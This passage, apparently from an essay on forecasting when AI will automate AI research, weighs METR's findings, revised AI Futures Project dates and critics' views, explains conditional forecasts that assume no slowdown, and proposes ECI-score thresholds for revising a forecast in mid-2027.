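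They compared this with simpler projections. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. Most of these projections use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

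Keeping only matching runs is a form of Bayesian updating, but it can mean treating an estimate as a fact. Suppose the model is right that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance, and that METR would report such a figure 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 7, which raises the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 23%. A forecaster who accepts the figure as probably true must also conclude that the August model was too confident. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Their new dates therefore depend on extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test.

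Zvi revised much less, because he had expected roughly this result from what the companies were already saying. He argued that anyone who needed a major update had made an earlier mistake. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project may be small. If he means 45% and they mean 55%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would move him from his estimate to theirs.

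Benjamin Todd extended the trend in another Anthropic dataset, a chart of how much of the company's research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Zvi cites this as a way to reach METR's conclusion without METR's report. But Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much Claude leads, and leading most tasks under supervision is still some way from replacing its supervisors.

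Some reactions concerned what would follow the milestone. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Such a prediction also depends on whether companies can control their systems. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away.

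Naam was not persuaded that AI was about to replace researchers. He accepted that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but attributed much of the publicly visible part to catching up. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attributed much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending but did not establish how much AI contributed. METR, however, was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. The two claims only partly conflict, because spending can also go on staff, data and experiments.

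Naam's main evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work has grown weakly. OpenAI also found only a small rise in its own rate of progress, which Mother Jones contrasts with METR's finding. This evidence can change the forecast noticeably without cancelling METR's. If these results are half as likely under "fast" as under "steady", the likelihood ratio in the worked example drops from 6 to 3. The chance of "fast" then falls from 60% to 43%, the median moves from 18 months to 22, and the chance within a year falls to 33%.

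### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a forecast is conditional: it gives the probability of the milestone if companies and governments don't hold development back. To get an unconditional forecast, the forecaster also needs the probability of a slowdown and a view of what it would do:

$$P(\text{by date}) = P(\text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{by date} \mid \text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{slowdown})\,P(\text{by date} \mid \text{slowdown})$$

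Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that starts now and halves the rate of progress. Her probability for the next year falls from 38% to 33%, and her median moves from 18 months to between 21 and 22. Both changes come from the possible slowdown, not from new evidence about AI's abilities. Fast progress can also make a slowdown more likely by alarming the people who could impose one, so she shouldn't treat the two as independent.

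Forecasters differ in which slowdowns their forecasts account for. Greenblatt's April probabilities account for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive policies to slow AI, which he says may be a mistake. The AI Futures Project didn't settle on its approach until August. Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts accounted for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed they didn't. Part of the difference between an older forecast and a newer one could therefore come from accounting for different slowdowns.

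A conditional forecast is also harder to score. If governments stop large training runs in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition didn't hold. Forecasters should say in advance how large a slowdown would violate the condition. Otherwise, they could blame any miss on a short delay at one company.

### Results to fix in advance

One way to make a disagreement testable is to write down what you expect instead, as Greenblatt did when he doubted Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. According to Redwood Research, his expectations for that date included that AI might about double the speed of research engineering inside leading companies, and that it would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day. He also expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027.

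A forecaster with a three-year forecast can do the same for her own revisions. I suggest the thresholds below for a check at the end of June 2027. They are based on how much the best public ECI score has risen over the previous 12 months, with every score taken from the same edition of the index. If the old trend continued, the rise would be about 14 points. With seven record-setting models spread over the year, the measured rate would have a typical error of about 1.4 points, so the thresholds are far enough apart to be useful.

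Each result must still hold when any one model is removed, and the records must come from at least two companies. If a company pauses training during the year, she should extend the period by the length of the pause. She should ignore a record on a single benchmark, a jump in revenue, staff claims of higher productivity and new predictions from chief executives. If none of the conditions holds, she keeps her current forecast. Every waiting period starts on the date of the check.

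- **Two years:** the ECI record rises by at least 21 points, which is 1.5 times the old rate.
- **18 months:** it rises by at least 28 points. A rise of 21 is enough if OpenAI's agents also reach 80% success on four-to-eight-hour tasks, with no shift towards easier kinds of work. Extending their improvement from March to October 2026 would give about 70%.
- **One year:** it rises by at least 42 points. A rise of 28 is enough if outside evaluators also find that a leading company is progressing at about 2.9 times its old rate, and that its AI systems regularly complete research projects lasting several weeks without human direction.
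- **Back to three years:** it rises by no more than 16 points, and the models that Anthropic had not released by October 2026 score close to the old trend once outsiders test them, with each model dated by the end of its training.
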